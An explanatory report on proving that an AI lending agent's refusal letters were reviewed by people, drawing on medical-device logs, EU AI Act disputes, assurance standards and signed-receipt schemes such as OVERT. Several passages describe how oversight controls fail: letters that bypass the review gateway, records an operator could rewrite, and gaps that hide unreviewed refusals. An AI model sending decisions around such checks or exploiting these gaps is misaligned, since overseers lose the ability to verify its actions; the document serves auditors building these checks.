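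In 2003, Kim Vicente and colleagues described a fatal case in the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia*. A 19-year-old woman received morphine after a caesarean section through a pump that gave a dose when she pressed a button. Her doctor had ordered 2 mg doses, up to 30 mg in four hours. The hospital had no cassette with 1 mg of morphine per millilitre, so the nurse used one with 5 mg per millilitre. The woman died seven and a half hours later. According to the researchers, the evidence was consistent with someone entering the concentration as 1 mg per millilitre.

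With that setting, the pump would have delivered 10 mg, in 2 millilitres, for each intended 2 mg dose. The four-hour limit would have allowed 150 mg. A log on such a pump would list a series of seemingly correct 2 mg doses, because the pump calculates the dose from the concentration it was given.

The log could show that somebody entered 1 mg per millilitre, and when, but not what was in the cassette. To find that out, an investigator would need the cassette itself or a second record, such as the pharmacy's note of which cassette the nurse collected. A pump that scans a barcode on the cassette removes much of the doubt, if the label is right. The log may also not show who entered the setting, since many pumps don't require staff to log in, and it can't show why they chose it.

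The lender's log has the same limit. If the agent misreads an applicant's income and the review screen shows only the agent's figure, the log will show that the review was done correctly, even though the figure was wrong. The lender should record the source of each figure and keep the original document for as long as the applicant can dispute the decision.

The hospital also has to copy the log before it puts the pump back into use, because new events can overwrite old ones. The lender should likewise copy the records of a disputed refusal as soon as a complaint arrives, rather than let them reach their normal deletion date.

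### Reports from outside

Reports of harm can expose a failure that the manufacturer's own records missed, but only if hospitals recognise the failure and report it. In 1986 the US government's audit office found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA, and were less likely to report the more serious ones. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990, so the figure is a poor guide to current rates, but underreporting continued.

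In the early 2010s, patients in several countries caught dangerous infections from duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass through the mouth into the gut. US Senate committee staff concluded in 2016 that none of the American hospitals with these outbreaks appeared to have sent the manufacturers the required form. The manufacturers had failures too. In 2018 an Olympus subsidiary pleaded guilty to not filing required reports about infections and agreed to pay $85 million.

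Under-reporting also makes it hard to estimate how common a failure is. Vicente and colleagues estimated that programming errors on the type of pump in their case had caused between 65 and 667 deaths over 22 million uses, including unreported deaths.

Applicants to the lender are even less likely to report a missing review. A nurse may notice that a patient has stopped breathing, but an applicant can't tell from a refusal letter whether anyone read the file. Ten complaints in a month could mean ten unreviewed letters or several hundred, so the lender should use complaints to find faults to investigate, but not to calculate a failure rate. As with appeals, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the reviews happened.

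### AI in medical devices under EU law

Medical devices that contain AI may fall under both EU device law and the AI Act. Whether both should apply has been in dispute for a year. The European Commission (2025) proposed a reform of device law that would also move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's list of product laws (Annex I), where the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where most don't. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a similar plan in the European Parliament because devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it.

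The plan failed in the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, complained that companies would still face parallel requirements under the two sets of rules, and named the reform of device law as the next chance to change this.

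Under current law, the high-risk duties for these devices begin in August 2028. The Commission can limit many of the manufacturer's duties where product law already covers them, but the adopted text doesn't let it limit deployers' duties under Article 26 on that ground. A hospital that uses a high-risk diagnostic system will therefore still have to assign competent overseers and keep the logs under its control, though it can keep only the logs that the manufacturer built the system to produce.

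This could change again. The Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026 and, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members do such testing, so they have an interest in keeping it compulsory.

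If devices move to Section B, Article 26 will no longer apply to the hospitals that use them. Under the Omnibus, the product laws in Section B are expected to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover how the provider designs and documents the system. Unless the device reform adds duties for hospitals, a manufacturer would have to build in a way for doctors to oversee the AI, but the AI Act would no longer require the hospital to assign anyone to do it.

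## Assemble the file and have it examined

The lender's evidence for the first 20 days of April is spread across the gateway, the review system, the dispatch team and an outside witness, rather than gathered in one place like a drug maker's batch record. The compliance officer has to collect it in a file that an outside examiner can check. The examiner may be an auditor or a member of the regulator's staff.

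### What goes in the file

| Item | What the lender includes | What the examiner learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim worksheet | The claim, period, record writers and decision rule, all fixed before 1 April | What would count as a failure |
| 2. System and policy versions | A dated list of every model, prompt, software release and policy in use, with hashes | Which rules applied to a given letter |
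| 3. Map of enforcement points | Every way a letter can leave, the check on each, and who can switch it off | Which routes have no check |
| 4. Receipts and checkpoints | The gateway's receipts and the name of the witness | What the gateway decided, and whether anyone changed the record later |
| 5. Attestation results | The hardware's signed statements, the source code and the measurement it should produce | Which program made the decisions |
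| 6. Reconciliation report | The raw logs, the matching rules and the original list of 22 unmatched letters | Which letters lack a valid review |
| 7. Human-review measures | Staff hours, planted errors and blind second reviews | Whether the reviewers catch mistakes |
| 8. Outages and exceptions | Every failure, override and restored backup, with times and the letters affected | When a control was not running |

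The order follows the examiner's work. A receipt that says "allowed" means little to someone who doesn't yet know which policy was in force.

The file should also list what it doesn't establish, such as whether any refusal was correct. Brandes already does this in records of changes to public registries, listing which claims each record supports and which it doesn't. Zhao advises companies to keep the completed worksheet with the public claim, so customers can see how much narrower the checked claim is.

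Software can assemble much of the file. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a product from their company that turns an AI system's activity records into evidence packages with hashes, mapped to articles of the AI Act. But the operator's own software supplies those records, so a package can be intact and still omit the 12 letters that are missing from the agent log.

### How the examiner works through it

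1. **Obtain keys and outside records.** The examiner gets the checkpoints from the witness, the envelope codes from the postal contractor and the list of planted letters from the tester. The gateway's public key comes from the attestation, after the examiner has checked it against the chip maker's certificates.
2. **Verify the signatures.** The examiner checks every receipt, rebuilds the Merkle tree and compares its root with the witness's checkpoints.
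3. **Match the code.** The examiner builds the gateway from its source code and compares the measurement with the attested one. If the lender has physical control of the server, a match is weaker evidence.
4. **Reconcile.** The examiner repeats the match from the raw logs instead of accepting the lender's report, and gets the same 22 letters.
5. **Draw cases.** The examiner reads all 22 cases and a random selection of the other 5,990, looking at the reviewers' reasons and the applicants' documents. The examiner also writes directly to some applicants to ask what they received.
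6. **Replay the decisions.** The examiner runs the stored inputs through the policy version named in each receipt. An "allowed" receipt for one of the 22 letters would mean that the gateway misapplied its rule or received false facts. If there is no receipt, the letter went round the gateway or the receipt was lost.
7. **Interview reviewers.** The examiner sees them without their manager, asks them to confirm some of their own approvals and has them show how they would overturn a refusal.
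8. **Report.** The examiner gives a verdict and names the record that would settle each open question.

Interviews come late so that the examiner can ask about particular letters. For example, a reviewer who supposedly approved a letter on 9 April may remember being on holiday that day.

### The finding on the 22 letters

Suppose the review system's outage records and backups show that it lost no entries. The 22 letters would then support this finding:

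> The lender sent 6,012 refusal letters from 1 to 20 April. The claim is that every refusal letter complied with version 4 of the review policy if the lender's agent decided the application. This is **contradicted** because ten letters broke the policy: seven had no review, and three differed from the version the reviewer approved. Twelve more letters had no review but are **undecidable**, because the records don't show whether the agent or an employee decided those applications. The dispatch system's record of which program requested the letters would settle the question. The other 5,990 letters each match an earlier, valid review. This finding does not establish whether the reviews were careful, whether the refusals were right, or who is legally responsible.

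Like the fourth email in Zhao's State E, the 12 letters appear in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, so it would be wrong to report "22 unreviewed refusals by the agent". The agent's compliance rate was 99.8% (5,990 of 6,000) if employees made all 12 decisions, and 99.6% (5,990 of 6,012) if the agent made them all.

### What an accountant would add

The lender could hire an accountant to examine the file in an assurance engagement, the kind of check Zhao adapted the worksheet from. The accountant would then give a written conclusion under ISAE 3000, which is reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022).

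For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion. For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work and reports only whether they found anything suggesting that the statement is materially wrong. Under the External Reporting Board's *SAE 3150 Assurance Engagements on Controls* (2015), the New Zealand standard for examining controls, limited-assurance tests of whether a control operated ordinarily go no further than discussions, observation and walk-throughs. Reasonable assurance ordinarily adds re-performing the control or examining how staff applied it. A lender could therefore get a clean limited-assurance report even if nobody had matched any letters.

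The report must also cover the right period. The accounting firm MHA describes a Type 1 report, which covers a control's design and existence, and a Type 2 report, which also covers whether the control worked. SAE 3150 ties design and implementation to a specified date, and operation to a period. The lender needs a Type 2 report for April. Good results in March don't justify less testing in April, and if the lender changed the gate on 10 April, the accountant has to test both versions.

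A report may use the "carve-out" method, which excludes an outside supplier's own controls and examines only how the company monitors that supplier. If a cloud provider hosts the gateway, the regulator should check whether the report covers the provider's controls.

Accountants also judge whether a failure is material, meaning that it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. An accountant used to financial controls might not consider ten bad letters in 6,000 material, and could then issue a clean report. The lender and the accountant should agree beforehand that even one unreviewed refusal is material, because the claim is that every refusal was reviewed.

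If the ten letters are material, the accountant can give a *qualified* conclusion, which accepts the claim "except for" them, or an *adverse* one, which rejects it. An accountant who can't get enough evidence may decline to give a conclusion. If both problems arise, as they would if the 12 open cases were material too, ISAE 3000 requires the report to describe each clearly. The standard also forbids the accountant from accepting a change in the terms without a reasonable justification, so the lender couldn't easily drop the worst week after seeing the results.

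Under SAE 3150, if the accountant samples a letter whose review log is missing and can't test it any other way, the letter counts as a failure, not as undecidable. This removes the incentive to lose the log.

According to Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for auditors, ISO 42006 sets requirements for auditing an organisation's AI management system but doesn't cover assurance of individual AI systems. A lender with a certificate for its management system may therefore never have had anyone examine its refusals.

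### Who pays the examiner

The company being examined can hire the examiner itself. ISAE 3000 requires the accountant to be independent, and normally to refuse the job if the client's restrictions would make a conclusion impossible. But the company can still choose a different firm next year if it dislikes this year's report.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. For the lender, the supervisor could choose the examiner, set the scope, and collect a fixed fee from the lender, so that the examiner would have no reason to please the lender.

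How any of this will work in law is unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers US proposals in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

### Make the file machine-readable

If every lender uses its own layout, a regulator needs new software for each file. One candidate for a common format is OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which NIST developed for cybersecurity. According to Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, the US government's programme for approving cloud services requires it. OSCAL has six kinds of document, which the lender could use as follows:

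| OSCAL document | What the lender would put in it |
|---|---|
| Catalog, a library of controls | "A credit officer reviews each refusal before it goes out" |
| Profile, the controls chosen for one use | The rules that apply to credit refusals |
| Component definition | How the gateway and dispatch system enforce the rules |
| Assessment plan | The examiner's tests and the decision rule |
| Assessment results | The verdicts, with values and times |
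| Plan of action and milestones | How and when the lender will fix the failures |

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties for AI, including the reason for choosing a threshold and whether a failed check blocks, warns or only logs. Software ignores any property it doesn't recognise, so older tools keep working but might not show that the lender's gate was only logging.

The paper tests the format on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 records. The model's data failed a check for age bias, with a ratio of 0.286 where the policy required more than 0.50, and the software automatically opened an item for repair. For the gender check, the results list a ratio of 0.818, which passes the 0.80 threshold, but the rates reported for women and men give 0.787, which would fail. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and an examiner who received only the word "pass" would have no reason to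 ask about it.

The software covers duties that apply before a system reaches the market but not monitoring once the system is in use, so nobody has yet used it to show that a control ran on live decisions. Regulators would also have to recognise the format for AI. The lead researcher founded the company that maintains the software.

### OVERT and its four levels

OVERT, set out in *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026), is a more direct attempt to standardise this evidence. It specifies signed receipts showing that controls ran, while the underlying content stays within the operator's systems. Version 1.0 appeared in March 2026 and version 1.1 in June.

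Glacis, the seller of receipts mentioned earlier, wrote the first draft of OVERT and maintains the verification tools, according to its *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026). In its *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2026), Glacis discloses three US provisional patent applications on related methods and irrevocably promises not to enforce patents against anyone who follows the standard. The policy also states that no single company controls registration or certification, although it directs enquiries to Glacis.

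Glacis' *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* describes four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What could still go wrong at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The operator declares its controls | The review step may never have run |
| AAL-2 | The controls are active on live requests | The lender may have no proof for past letters |
| AAL-3 | Each decision produces a signed, chained receipt, but the operator controls the notary that signs | The lender could rewrite the chain and sign it again |
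| AAL-4 | The notary and a qualified assessor are both independent of the operator | A letter could avoid the control and leave no receipt |

The top level is an improvement because it takes the signing key away from the lender. But the ladder doesn't require reconciliation with an outside record of actions, so an AAL-4 claim would not by itself show that every refusal was reviewed. Anyone who sees "AAL-4" in a contract should also ask what it means. *We Couldn't Ship Our Own AI* (Braidwood, 2026), the launch post by Glacis' chief executive, calls that level "hardware-rooted", whereas the ladder defines it by independence. A secure chip on the lender's premises might be hardware-rooted without being independent.

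Glacis rates its own product at AAL-3. Its published sample receipt, which uses demonstration data, records that 14 rules ran but has no field labelled as a policy hash, so an examiner couldn't tell from that receipt alone which rules ran.

OVERT appears to have no public independent test and no named user outside Glacis. The closest thing is *Building the infrastructure to close the gap*, an interview with a Glacis co-founder by DiMe, a health technology organisation that counts Glacis as a partner. She describes an unnamed health system that required AI vendors to submit independent evidence to be considered, but she doesn't say that the evidence had to follow OVERT. A lender can borrow OVERT's receipt fields, but shouldn't expect a regulator to recognise its levels.

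### Rival proposals

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes a scheme from the company Certisyn with three levels: Documented, Operational and Adversarial-ready. A company's overall level is normally the lowest it reaches in any of eight areas, so a good logging system can't hide poor access control. The draft promises results that outsiders can reconstruct, but its scope excludes the scoring method they would need to recalculate the score.

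Two further drafts concern proof for individual decisions. *OMP Domain Profile* (2026) addresses the logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act, and *OMP AI Insurance Profile* (2026) addresses insurance claims.

All three are individual Internet-Drafts. Certisyn's is not backed by an IETF working group, expires on 13 February 2027 and may be cited only as "work in progress". A supplier that advertises such a draft as an "IETF standard" is misleading its customers.

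The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June, has broader backing. It aims to turn existing standards into criteria that an assessor can test. Its founding members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Mastercard and Siemens, according to *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026). Dawson, whose company insures AI risks and was the first insurer to join, argues that insurers will trust criteria more if no single company owns them. That is a fair point against a standard written by one vendor, but several of Appia's members also build the systems that assessors would examine.

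### How much effort to make

Few uses of AI justify everything in the file. The right amount of evidence depends on how much harm a missed check could do and whether anyone has a reason to hide that a check was missed.

| Stakes | Example | What to do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent asks applicants for missing payslips | Write the claim down, keep a dispatch log that the agent can't edit, match it to the approvals every month, and send planted test messages | An administrator who edits the logs, altered gateway software, and reviewers who approve without reading |
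| Medium | The agent refuses loans, and nobody suspects the lender of dishonesty | Add a gate that fails closed, saved receipts, hourly checkpoints with an outside witness, planted errors and a yearly outside examination | A replaced gateway that keeps signing, false reviews, and teams that agree to hide letters |
| High | A regulator suspects hidden refusals, or a mistake could injure someone | Add an attested gateway on a third party's hardware, records from outside parties, blind second reviews, and an examiner the regulator chooses | Actions that leave no outside trace, outside parties who collude, and errors that every reviewer would make |

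The lender can use different levels for different actions by the same agent. It should move an action up a level after an unexplained mismatch, because a mismatch may be the first sign that somebody is hiding something.

### Confidential files and busy regulators

A complete file contains bank statements, employees' names and a map of every way around the controls, which would be very useful to an intruder. The lender can divide the file in two and give the regulator the worksheet, the totals, the checkpoints and the list of unmatched letter numbers. The letters and the map stay in a secure room, where the examiner can read them.

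Hashes can't replace that visit, because the examiner has to read a letter to judge whether the reviewer's reason makes sense. The examiner's notes should identify cases by number, because accountants have to keep their working papers and would otherwise create another store of applicants' personal data.

Regulators may also lack the staff to examine such files. The EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because national authorities weren't ready. Suppose a supervisor oversees 200 lenders, and a full examination takes one examiner ten working days. Examining each lender once a year would take 2,000 working days, which would require about ten full-time examiners.

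Software can check signatures and match letters for all 200 lenders each month if their files share a format. The examiners can then visit lenders with unexplained gaps. They should also visit some lenders at random, because a lender that hides letters well will submit a file with no gaps.
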